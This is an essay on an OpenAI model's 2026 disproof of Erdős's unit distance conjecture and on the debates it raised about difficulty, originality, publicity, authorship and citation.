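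The second condition was demanding because the conjecture had survived for so long. *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, recalls a session in Budapest at which Erdős posed one problem after another. Counterexamples quickly disproved some of them, while a few remained unsolved. A conjecture that had stood since 1946 looked true.

Tsimerman came closest to meeting all of Bloom's conditions. He looked for a counterexample using only number fields of bounded degree, though he did think of letting the degree grow. He describes that approach as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region the points should fill, whether to use large products, and how much splitting to demand, which affects how hard the fields are to find. With all these choices open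 at once, he found it hard to keep any guiding intuition. The calculation for a fixed field would not have encouraged him either.

Litt is more interested in what the episode shows about how mathematicians work. He compares it with the finite field Kakeya conjecture, proved by Zeev Dvir, and the sensitivity conjecture, proved by Hao Huang, two other well-known problems whose solutions turned out to be short and clever. Specialists could miss such solutions because they settle on a poor approach or a mistaken belief, or because the solution uses ideas from a field they do not know. If so, Litt writes, the incentives to specialize "have cost us some high-quality science".

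OpenAI helped the model meet the first two of Bloom's conditions by giving it the problem and a prompt that did not favour a proof over a disproof. The model met the other two by itself. But models, like people, can do worse when a problem seems too hard. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who tried GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős's problems in December 2025, found that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), they learned to write prompts that made a problem seem easier than it was.

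### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers's research group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge has been trying to define what makes a mathematical problem hard. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers proposes to measure a proof by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts".

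An expert can do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints, so Gowers suggests 2^k + t as a better measure, where t is the time needed to rebuild the proof once the right hint is known. Each extra bit doubles the first term, so a model that can try a thousand times as many ideas as a person can make up for a missing hint only about ten bits longer than a person can.

The length also depends on how one encodes the hints. Gowers imagines a book in which often useful advice has a short code, so that "look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might take one bit each. But advice that goes against a strong belief carries more information than the length of its code suggests. By the usual formula for information, an expert who gives the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false gains log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits when told to look for a counterexample. Gowers had thought about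 the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove it.

That advice is the first hint in Gowers's reconstruction of the unit distance proof. The second, also generic, is to go back to Erdős's grid and look for something to generalize. Gowers thinks the next steps need no further hints, because it is natural to treat the grid points as Gaussian integers and then to replace the rational numbers by a totally real field L and Q(i) by L(i).

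Gowers asked Sawin for the third hint, and Sawin suggested trying number fields of increasing degree while keeping the norms of the prime ideals bounded. Sawin thought this would have helped an expert make substantial progress, but probably not enough to make the rest of the proof an exercise. Gowers still concludes that the full list of hints is fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in print and an expert would need at most a prompt to look those up.

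He admits that this is speculation. Nobody has counted the bits, and people who already know a proof can easily pick out the few generic hints that lead to it. Tsimerman was already looking for a counterexample in number fields and stopped at the choice that the third hint would have settled, which suggests that this hint helps a lot. Once a solver has the right hint, though, the remaining work seems manageable, since GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture after Xiao Ma gave it a small hint.

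The measure helps explain why Gowers felt relieved. When Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, first told him of the result on a video call, Gowers misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might "be all over for mathematicians very soon", and learned only the next morning that the result was a disproof. A proof seemed to require a major new idea. Guth and Katz had needed several surprising ideas for the distinct distances problem, and Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed a much longer set of hints to find their proof. He could imagine finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, though he does not say that this one was found that way.

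Despite his relief, he thought highly of the result. If a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He called the solution a milestone and wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. These judgements are consistent with a short set of hints, because editors consider a theorem's importance and the quality of the argument, and a proof can be excellent on both counts without many surprising steps.

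Gowers also doubted that AI would remain limited to proofs of this kind. He thought that would happen only if models searched through possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious sign of this in the chain of thought. He bet that progress would not level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not easily dismiss as easier than they had looked. He assumed that models would keep getting cheaper to run. Even if progress stopped, he thought people would find it very hard to compete with AI at solving problems, because proofs that need many hints are hard for people too.

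A problem's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. Mitra (2026), in *Bong Context*, reports trying GPT-5.5 on open problems from Mitra's own papers that were much less deep than the unit distance problem. The model failed, even with a prompt rewritten to match OpenAI's in style and content. When Mitra asked ChatGPT why, it suggested that Erdős's problem was "culturally saturated", which Mitra took to mean that famous mathematicians cared about Erdős's problem and not Mitra's. In Gowers's terms, a large literature may replace some of the hints. But the comparison is unequal, because GPT-5.5 is not the internal model that found the original disproof, and it also needed a hint for the unit distance problem.

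### Whether the same experts would have found it

Wood thinks people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the model's success. She believes the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's proof. She adds that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to look, to assemble such a group, or to persuade its members to take part.

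She means a short time. Sawin says in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* that OpenAI's email reached him on a Friday night or Saturday morning. He thought about it all weekend and by Monday had decided to write his own paper.

The group's work in that time shows that it had the necessary skills. Its members simplified the proof and connected it with earlier work in several fields. Bloom, Sawin and two others disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers only about a week after OpenAI's announcement. But these mathematicians already knew that fields of growing degree could work, which was the hardest thing to see beforehand.

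The group Wood imagines would also start with valuable information. Being told to find a counterexample is Gowers's first hint, and the choice of number theorists for the group would suggest where to look. Tsimerman had both advantages and did not succeed. Colleagues might have talked him out of his doubts about increasing the degree, or the group might have done the calculation for a fixed field and lost interest. He warns in the companion paper that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

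This group would plausibly have found a counterexample eventually, but there is little evidence that a few days would have been enough. Nobody can test this now, because the suitable experts have seen the answer. Sawin makes a weaker claim than Wood. He says that people could have had the idea and that he can see why it was hard to have, but he doesn't say how long they would have needed.

If Wood is right, the model's main contribution was the attention it gave the problem. Litt notes that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. At first, the models solved few. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures from Bloom's website, and in January 2026 announced solutions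 to four, along with forgotten published solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5 per cent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A company can run a model on all 652 problems that were still open on the site in August, whereas no one could assemble nine leading mathematicians for each of them.

The value of this attention depends on how many problems have solutions that experts have merely overlooked. Mathematicians had thought that few famous problems did. Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding such a case, but guessed that such cases would soon prove to be "not that rare". Wood thought that people should perhaps spend more time playing devil's advocate.

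### Whether the idea was original

Shankar gave the model the most credit. He wrote that current models are more than helpers because they can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement and its use of number theory elegant and clever. He stressed that the AI had succeeded where many excellent researchers had tried and failed, but he did not say that its methods were new.

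Bubeck was more modest about his own company's model, telling Scientific American that it had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". In the same article, his colleague Mark Sellke called the construction totally different from the square grid, while Bloom describes it in the companion paper as a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of that grid. Both descriptions are partly right. The method gives Erdős's grid when K is Q(i), but the new point sets get their extra unit distances from raising the degree, which has no counterpart in the grid.

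According to the strongest version of the recombination view, published in Understanding AI, the model extended an existing construction without pioneering any technique, and its work somewhat resembled AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise a numerical score. In November 2025, Terence Tao and three other mathematicians reported on its performance on 67 optimization problems. It beat the best published results on some of them.

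This comparison leaves out what made the unit distance problem difficult. A system like AlphaEvolve needs a score that improves as it gets closer to a solution. Moving from Q(i) to another fixed field doesn't change the growth rate of the number of unit distances, so a search that kept only improvements would have had nothing to guide it further. The model had to pursue fields of increasing degree before there was any evidence that this would work.

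Sawin told Gizmodo that people had already tried constructions from number theory, and that growing degree was the key thing the AI had realized and they had not. Tsimerman, however, said he had thought of this but had not believed in it enough to work it out. The model went further than he did by finding the combination of fixed primes, a fixed window and bounded root discriminants that turned the idea into a proof.

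Whether to call that a new idea is partly a matter of convention. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Gasarch writes that the necessary ideas existed but the right combination was hard to find, and that the line between combining known ideas and coming up with new ones is very thin. He also questions whether people are good at coming up with new ideas either. In his codes of 1986, Hendrik Lenstra also applied existing towers of number fields to a problem from another subject, and the companion paper cites the codes as his own contribution. By the same standard, the model's construction was original. It was a smaller leap than Guth and Katz's proof, which brought new tools into combinatorial geometry. It also looks smaller if, as Tao suggests, somebody might have reached the same result by modifying Erdős's grid in stages.

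Some sceptics object to calling the model a mathematician at all. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compares such models to the software that let architects design more daring buildings but did not make the computer a better architect than its users. Newport thinks the real technical news is that the model searched systematically in its chain of thought, without the elaborate scaffolding of earlier tools.

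But his analogy relies partly on a mistaken account. He writes that professional mathematicians identified the counterexample within a long transcript, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a proof, but the model's final answer was already a complete proof. An architect who uses design software decides what to build, whereas no person chose this construction or even suggested looking for one.

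*A Discovery by Accident?*, by vzocca, raises a different objection. It accepts the proof but considers it a striking product of "truth-blind generation", not evidence of mathematical understanding. The published chain of thought, though edited, fits this description poorly, because the model checked its first estimate against a proven upper bound and found that something was missing. The dispute about understanding also has little bearing on which theorems a model can prove.

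Sawin's overall assessment was less enthusiastic than most in the companion paper. He thought the proof was not much cleverer than the best earlier AI solutions of Erdős's problems, though the new idea was more technically intricate and the problem much better known. He judged the result to be "somewhere in between" the end of human mathematics and nothing.

### How the May predictions fared

Mathematicians' forecasts had proved too cautious even before the announcement. On April 16 Bloom published a list of ten of Erdős's best problems, partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to eventually make some progress on at least a couple of the ten. About three weeks later the model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which was on the list.

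Reactions in May ranged from despair to calm. The graduate students who told Aaronson the news were morose and wondered whether everything would soon be over for young mathematicians. Aaronson suggested that AI might be picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed for accidental reasons, but stressed that this described only the present. He wrote that new systems might or might not soon hit a wall, and that people would find out from experience before long. Gasarch described one possible future in which such results would be rare, because the "perfect storm" of a counterexample, known mathematics and an interesting question might not recur for a while.

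By August 1 it was clear that the unit distance result was not an isolated success. That day OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three other Erdős problems.

One later OpenAI proof is a good test of Gowers's bet, because several of the excuses available in May do not apply to it. It concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, though they may share entangled quantum particles. If the players cannot win a single round with certainty, their chance of winning every round falls as more rounds are played at once. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that this chance falls at least as fast as some power of the number of rounds. The AI proved that it falls exponentially, which Yuen had left open.

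The AI's quantum parallel repetition result is a proof, not a counterexample. A mistaken belief about the answer can't explain why the problem stayed open, since Yuen had always meant to return to it and prove exponential decay. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the AI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem about a month before, and it had not made much progress, so the success is also evidence against a plateau in AI's mathematical ability.

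One of Litt's explanations still fits. Yuen thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know the additional techniques collectively. The proof therefore resembles the unit distance disproof in applying methods from one field to a problem in another, as Bloom had expected AI to do in many areas.

Litt had also predicted that AI would soon matter in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where its impact in May was minimal. He says that many people in this area work on long programmes instead of separate problems, and that its well-known questions seldom yield to a clever argument without new theory. OpenAI's October collection includes a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which belongs to a neighbouring field. The paper supports Litt's prediction less strongly than the quantum result supports Gowers's, because its Lean code proves only a corollary.

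AI has also supplied ideas to mathematicians who were already working on a problem. Sawin said in May that he had not found AI very effective for this, and thought it did better in combinatorics than in more technical areas. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Pro gave Pohoata the decisive idea for the minimal distance problem, which was to use integers of trace 0. The idea is short and uses only standard algebra, so it would score low on Gowers's measure, but an expert who was looking for a better construction had not thought of it.

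By December 2026 Gowers had clearly been right to bet against a plateau, and Aaronson's wall had not appeared. Understanding AI had forecast a period in which people would list problems, models would solve them, and people would digest the results. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, was working this way in the summer. He told Quanta Magazine that language models "are clearly better at thinking and doing math than I am", but that the proofs he writes from their answers are simpler, more general and easier to read.

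Alon, who has solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tsimerman wrote in May that it was "not yet robustly true" that AI could work in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. Alon thinks that pay is only part of the reason first-rate mathematicians make this move, and that AI companies may be "where the action now is".

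## OpenAI's October 2025 claim and the dispute over publicity

Some of the scepticism about the May announcement goes back to October 2025, when OpenAI staff wrote on the social network X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Other people had already published those solutions, and OpenAI's staff had to withdraw the claim.

### The October posts

The first post, which Sébastien Bubeck wrote on October 12, was accurate. It said that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by discovering that someone had solved it 20 years before. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) shows how the wording then changed. Mark Sellke reported ten such problems that were "listed as open", along with partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found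 solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

Thomas Bloom lists a problem as "open" on his website when he personally knows of no paper that solves it, so a listed problem may already have been solved. He explained this in a reply to Weil, which Nusca (2025) quotes in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. He started the list in 2023 partly because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were years old.

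Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had spread the claim apologized. The Decoder criticized Bubeck for also using the phrase "found solutions" when he knew what the model had done. The phrase "previously unsolved" was false, while "found solutions" was ambiguous because it could mean locating published solutions.

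The false claim came from OpenAI's staff, but some critics wrongly blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But Bubeck's first post had said that the solution to problem 339 was 20 years old, and Bloom described the model's output as references. Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration. Such searches are hard when papers on the same question use different terms or appear in different fields.

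### Easier problems and Bloom's top ten

In the following months AI systems did solve some Erdős problems for the first time, though people kept making mistakes about what was new. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev, who later produced the complete Lean proof of the unit distance theorem, ran Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, on one of the problems. He concluded that Aristotle had solved "a" version of it but not "the" version.

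On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto announced on Bloom's site that he and Liam Price had used a language model to solve problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had made this kind of mistake, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

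By January 4 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody found an earlier solution, and Aristotle confirmed the logic of the proof. But nine of the 13 solutions that the DeepMind-led team reported that month were already in the literature.

The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* cites Terence Tao's count that people had solved about 380 of roughly 1,000 Erdős problems by September 2025. People, AI systems or both solved about 50 more in early 2026. Several of the new solutions were a few pages long or resembled hard homework exercises. Tao called the problems that AI had solved "easier", according to the Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026).

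The solution of problem 1196 was one of the more significant results before the unit distance disproof. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. People who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability theory. A GPT model instead worked with the original formulation, and Tao told Nature that its solution implicitly connected numbers with probability. Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", though he had not thought so of the other recent AI solutions.

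Bloom worried that these successes were giving people the wrong idea about Erdős. In his post "Top 10 Erdős Problems" of April 16, 2026, he wrote that some mathematicians had begun to "grow dismissive" because they had seen AI solve simple problems from his site and assumed the rest were also "of the level of olympiad problems". He listed problems that had resisted serious work for decades. The unit distance problem was the only one from discrete geometry. He had considered including the distinct distances problem, but Guth and Katz had already almost solved it.

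Bloom wrote the post before OpenAI's model found the disproof, and he had publicly contradicted the company six months earlier. His choice is therefore good evidence that mathematicians considered the problem important before OpenAI had any reason to promote it.

### What OpenAI did differently in May

Several news outlets compared the two announcements. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes TechCrunch, which reminded readers that OpenAI had made a similarly bold claim before. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that Bloom, who had objected in October, was now among the commentators. The main differences were:

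| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Posts by staff on X | Announcement with two papers |
| Outside experts | Bloom corrected the claim afterwards | Number theorists confirmed the proof beforehand |
| New mathematics | None in the ten solutions | A proof that anyone could read |
| Record of the run | None in the posts | The prompt and the model's final answer |
| Outcome | Deleted posts and apologies | A theorem that Lean verified in June |

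OpenAI was also much less likely to repeat its October mistake with this problem. A published solution to an obscure problem can go unnoticed for 20 years, but combinatorialists would almost certainly have heard of a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper found closely related ideas in the literature, but no earlier disproof.

OpenAI chose these mathematicians and asked for their comments, so they were not a random sample of the profession. But Scientific American reports that they wrote the companion paper without the company's direct involvement, and the paper includes several criticisms. OpenAI's announcement is more selective. It quotes Bloom saying that mathematicians have learned something about discrete geometry from the result, but stops just before the next paragraph, where he says that some people in the area may be disappointed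 by how little they learn from it.

### The disputed wording

In its announcement, OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem "central to a subfield of mathematics". It also emphasized that the model was general-purpose. Critics questioned all of these descriptions, some of which are better supported than others.

OpenAI's claim that the disproof was a first holds up, but only with its qualifications. AI had already solved less important Erdős problems, such as number 728, and two days after OpenAI's announcement Google reported that its system had autonomously solved nine more, two of them over 50 years old. Understanding AI says only that the disproof was "arguably" the first AI proof to resolve a major open conjecture. But none of the critics named an earlier example of similar importance. Earlier in 2026, an article in Scientific American had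 described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Litt, who had followed the earlier AI solutions closely, called the disproof the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far.

The dispute about "autonomously" is partly about which stages of the work count. On the blog Computational Complexity, William Gasarch asks whether the proof was AI-generated or AI-assisted, and cites Gary Marcus as arguing for "assisted". Marcus's post relies on Cal Newport's mistaken claim that mathematicians extracted the proof from a transcript. Gasarch suspects the two descriptions lie on a continuum, but he chooses "generated" because he trusts the people who wrote the companion paper.

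People contributed before and after the run. Bloom had collected the problems and, where Erdős was ambiguous, worked out the most sensible version. OpenAI's staff chose which problems to try, and people checked and rewrote the answer. Understanding AI therefore calls the whole result a human-AI collaboration, but accepts that the model found the proof on its own. The statement on AI use in OpenAI's paper makes the narrower claim that the model solved the problem "in a completely automated fashion".

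Nobody outside the company watched the run, so this narrower claim rests mainly on OpenAI's word. Xiao Ma's experiment with GPT-5.5 gives it some independent support, but that model had a hint.

Noga Alon calls the unit distance problem arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, and a standard reference book from 2005 describes it the same way. Both support calling it "central to a subfield". Gowers calls it famous "in my mathematical circles at least". Wood and Shankar had never heard of it, but they are number theorists.

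Calling a problem central, rather than just well known, suggests that other work depends on the answer. This is true of the unit distance conjecture to some extent, since it would have implied a nearly optimal bound for distinct distances. "Central to a subfield" is a reasonable description, but the announcement later places the problem "at the center of an active field", which is a broader claim.

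The term "general-purpose" can describe how a model was built or the range of tasks it can do well. OpenAI uses it mainly in the first sense. Marcus objects that outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained the model, how it performed on other tests, or how general its success was even within mathematics. The documents describe the training only in broad terms, so they do not resolve his objection.

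The disproof is also weak evidence for generality in the second sense. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician quoted in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), considers it a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. OpenAI gave its model this kind of task. Newport argued that if the model were more generally brilliant, the company would have shown it solving profitable problems for businesses. That does not follow, since a company can publish one success without publishing all of them. But OpenAI's announcement goes from this proof to possible uses in biology, engineering and medicine, about which the proof provides no direct evidence.

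### Failures and costs

Another complaint was that OpenAI had published one success without saying how many problems or prompts had failed. Marcus summed this up as "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Wood makes a similar criticism in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. She adds that many mathematicians know from experience how often AI offers a wrong proof, but people without this experience can easily draw the wrong conclusions.

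OpenAI's published success rates do not settle this complaint, because they cover only the unit distance problem and the company could choose which success to announce. DeepMind's result of 9 solutions from 353 problems is easier to interpret because it includes the failures.

A more systematic test came in late summer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that individual AI successes "fall short of a systematic study". Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, based on their interest and difficulty. Every model gets the same problems and budget and must work without human help. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, says it wanted to make the informal use of Erdős problems as a test of AI more rigorous.

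The benchmark does not supply the missing number for May, because it uses different models and excludes problems that AI had already solved. It also accepts only solutions written in Lean, so a three-page proof like the unit distance disproof would score nothing unless the model could also formalize the number theory behind it, which took 1.2 million lines of code. The share of these problems that the model could solve with a correct proof in ordinary mathematical language may therefore be well above 3 per cent.

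The cost of the original run is still unknown. Newport guessed, without giving figures, that the model was "massively expensive" to use, and suggested that the future lay with smaller models trained for mathematics. Knowing the cost would help show whether a university could afford to use such a model on hundreds of problems.

### Commercial interest

Quanta Magazine describes the AI solutions of Erdős problems as, in effect, "a series of PR coups" for large technology companies. Newport thought OpenAI's experiment might have been more about marketing a new model than advancing mathematics, but he doubted that the announcement was good business news, because few markets are smaller than academic mathematics. A mathematician who commented on Marcus's post said that pure mathematics makes ideal advertising, even if hardly anyone pays for it, because people associate it with enormous intelligence.

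OpenAI was not selling the unit distance model in May, but the model's success still advertised what the company's future products might do. In July, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This interest is a good reason to be careful with claims that only OpenAI can check, such as how it trained the model and how many attempts it made. It gives little reason to doubt the theorem, because nine mathematicians published their own version of the proof in May and Lean verified the full theorem in June. On November 3, Garland (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, still advised readers to remain sceptical until human experts had had enough time to test the proof, and mentioned the October 2025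 episode as a warning.

### What "solved" means

Garland's headline says that AI solved the problem, but the article says that it is not yet solved. Other reports used the word just as loosely. Scientific American began by saying that the conjecture "has at last been solved", though it explained further down that the model had not shown its construction to be the best possible. Ars Technica titled its report *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

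The confusion arises because "the unit distance problem" can refer to two questions. The first is whether Erdős's conjectured bound is true, which the model answered completely. OpenAI put this question in its prompt, but called it the "planar unit-distance problem". The second is how fast u(n) grows, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds is still wide.

Garland also writes that the new arrangement has a "significantly higher" number of pairs at distance 1, which is true only for enormous sets. Understanding AI drew a small set built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. A square grid with only 1,296 points has 7,632 unit distances.

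## Authorship, credit and publication

OpenAI's paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. The company's statement on AI use mentions its own researchers and the outside mathematicians who confirmed the proof, but does not name them. OpenAI's May announcement, *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, credits the disproof to "an internal OpenAI model", and Alon and colleagues also attribute the theorem to the model.

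### The author line

Other mathematicians did credit individuals. Sawin credits a team of three, in which Lijie Chen used the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. He leaves out Hongxun Wu, who started the runs with Chen. William Gasarch gave the same three names in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*. When a reader objected to the author line, Gasarch replied that perhaps all three should have been authors.

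Sébastien Bubeck disagreed in the comments. He called the disproof "truly an openai-wide achievement" because a lot goes into creating a model that can produce such a result. He thought it inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel". Gasarch deferred to him.

Bubeck's argument supports a long list of authors better than an empty one. Lance Fortnow, who shares the blog with Gasarch, agrees with Bubeck about OpenAI's paper, but in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) he compares it with the paper that verified the Higgs boson. That paper's author line contains only "ATLAS Collaboration", but it lists nearly three thousand names at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes its paper.

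He also wants at least one corresponding author, who could handle legal matters. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not accept AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest, or manage copyright and licences. The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar rule in 2023. OpenAI's author line does not break the committee's rule, since a company is a legal entity and can do all three. But no named person answers for the paper, which matters less than usual because other people have verified the theorem.

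None of the main papers appears to have been published in a journal so far, so no journal has had to rule on the author line. OpenAI posted its paper on its own website. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (June 2026) cites it as a manuscript, and Lee and colleagues listed the companion paper and Sawin's paper as preprints in July. Timothy Gowers and Jacob Tsimerman said they would have accepted the result for leading journals, but neither was refereeing a submission.

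### The missing references

In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the AI's paper did not properly cite earlier work on closely related ideas. If a person had written it, she says, mathematicians would assume that the author had found the ideas without knowing the earlier work, because professional norms require people to cite work that influenced them. That assumption is hard to make about a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

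The model's answer has no references, though the prompt did not ask for any. It names some of the theorems it uses after their discoverers, such as Shafarevich and Chebotarev. For the towers of fields, it relies on "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting". This description is partly fair, since Alon and colleagues also call such consequences of the theory widely used. But readers can't use it to find the mathematicians who worked out how to make primes split throughout a tower.

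OpenAI added references when people edited the proof for publication. The published paper has 30, about half on distances and combinatorics and half on number theory and group theory. The editors also added a remark that traces the construction of the fields to work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood and her colleagues had received an earlier draft, so her complaint may apply to that draft more than to the published paper. Some gaps remain, however:

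| Earlier work | Model's answer | OpenAI's paper | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golod and Shafarevich on infinite towers | Named, no reference | Cited | Cited |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on making primes split in towers | Not named | Cited | Cited |
| Ellenberg and Venkatesh on products in the same ideal class | Not named | Not cited | Cited |
| Lenstra, and Litsyn and Tsfasman, on codes and sphere packings from towers | Not named | Not cited | Cited |

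Fortnow calls the paper's list of references "healthy", but it does not include Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues name them in their abstract as a source of one of the crucial ideas, and Sawin also credits them in his introduction.

A missing reference does not prove that the model copied anything. Alon and colleagues write only that the ideas may be attributed to these authors "at least in retrospect". The model could have learned an argument in training, read it online during the run, or worked it out on its own. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. There is no comparable public evidence for Ellenberg and Venkatesh, whose argument relies on the pigeonhole principle, a tool every mathematician knows. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing a list of the pages the model opened.

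A norm of citing the work that influenced a result does not work well here, because nobody can rely on a model's account of what influenced it. A more practical rule would be to cite any earlier work that contains the same idea, whether or not the model used it. The companion paper does this for the unit distance proof, but doing so took nine mathematicians with a wide knowledge of the literature.

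The problem came up again with a proof that OpenAI released in October, which showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. But in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Wood had made the same complaint about the unit distance paper six months earlier.

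### Whether anyone agreed to this use

Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote their papers, had in mind that an AI might use them to derive headline results, perhaps with significant financial consequences. He also asks whether all mathematicians who post their work on arXiv want it to be freely available to AI. Better references would not answer these questions, and he thinks the "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies" deserves more attention. OpenAI's paper credits the three mathematicians but does not discuss consent.

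Mathematicians have never needed permission to apply a published theorem, even for profit. If an employee of OpenAI had read the three authors' work and used it to disprove the conjecture, a citation would have been enough. But a company can now copy a whole literature into the training data of a commercial product. The authors have no say in this and may never learn whether their papers were included.

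The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of principles and recommendations by mathematicians and other scholars, objects that many models rely on data obtained by exploiting licences that weren't written with AI in mind, or by violating copyright. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far this applies to the unit distance model, because the company has not disclosed the model's training data.

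The Declaration's remedy combines two different standards: a ban on using material as training data without consent, which would require companies to ask first, and an opt-out in publishing agreements, which would allow the use until an author objects. Neither would have fully covered this case, because the model could open websites while it worked. It could therefore have read a freely available paper even if OpenAI had left that paper out of its training data.

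Mathematicians also have a strong interest in keeping their papers open. Jim Portegies, who convened the Declaration's working group, says in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) that openness lets anyone see new research and build on it. He complains that technology companies do not reciprocate. Google DeepMind, for example, announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In May, OpenAI released the mathematics more quickly than DeepMind had, but was no more open about how it had built the model.

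### Who should receive the credit

Bubeck would credit everyone who helped build the model. The same reasoning would extend credit to the mathematicians whose papers served as training data, since they also contributed to what the model can do. Fortnow argues against making them authors, because mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on and do not add them to the author list. His answer depends on those people being cited, so Wood's complaint matters for authorship too.

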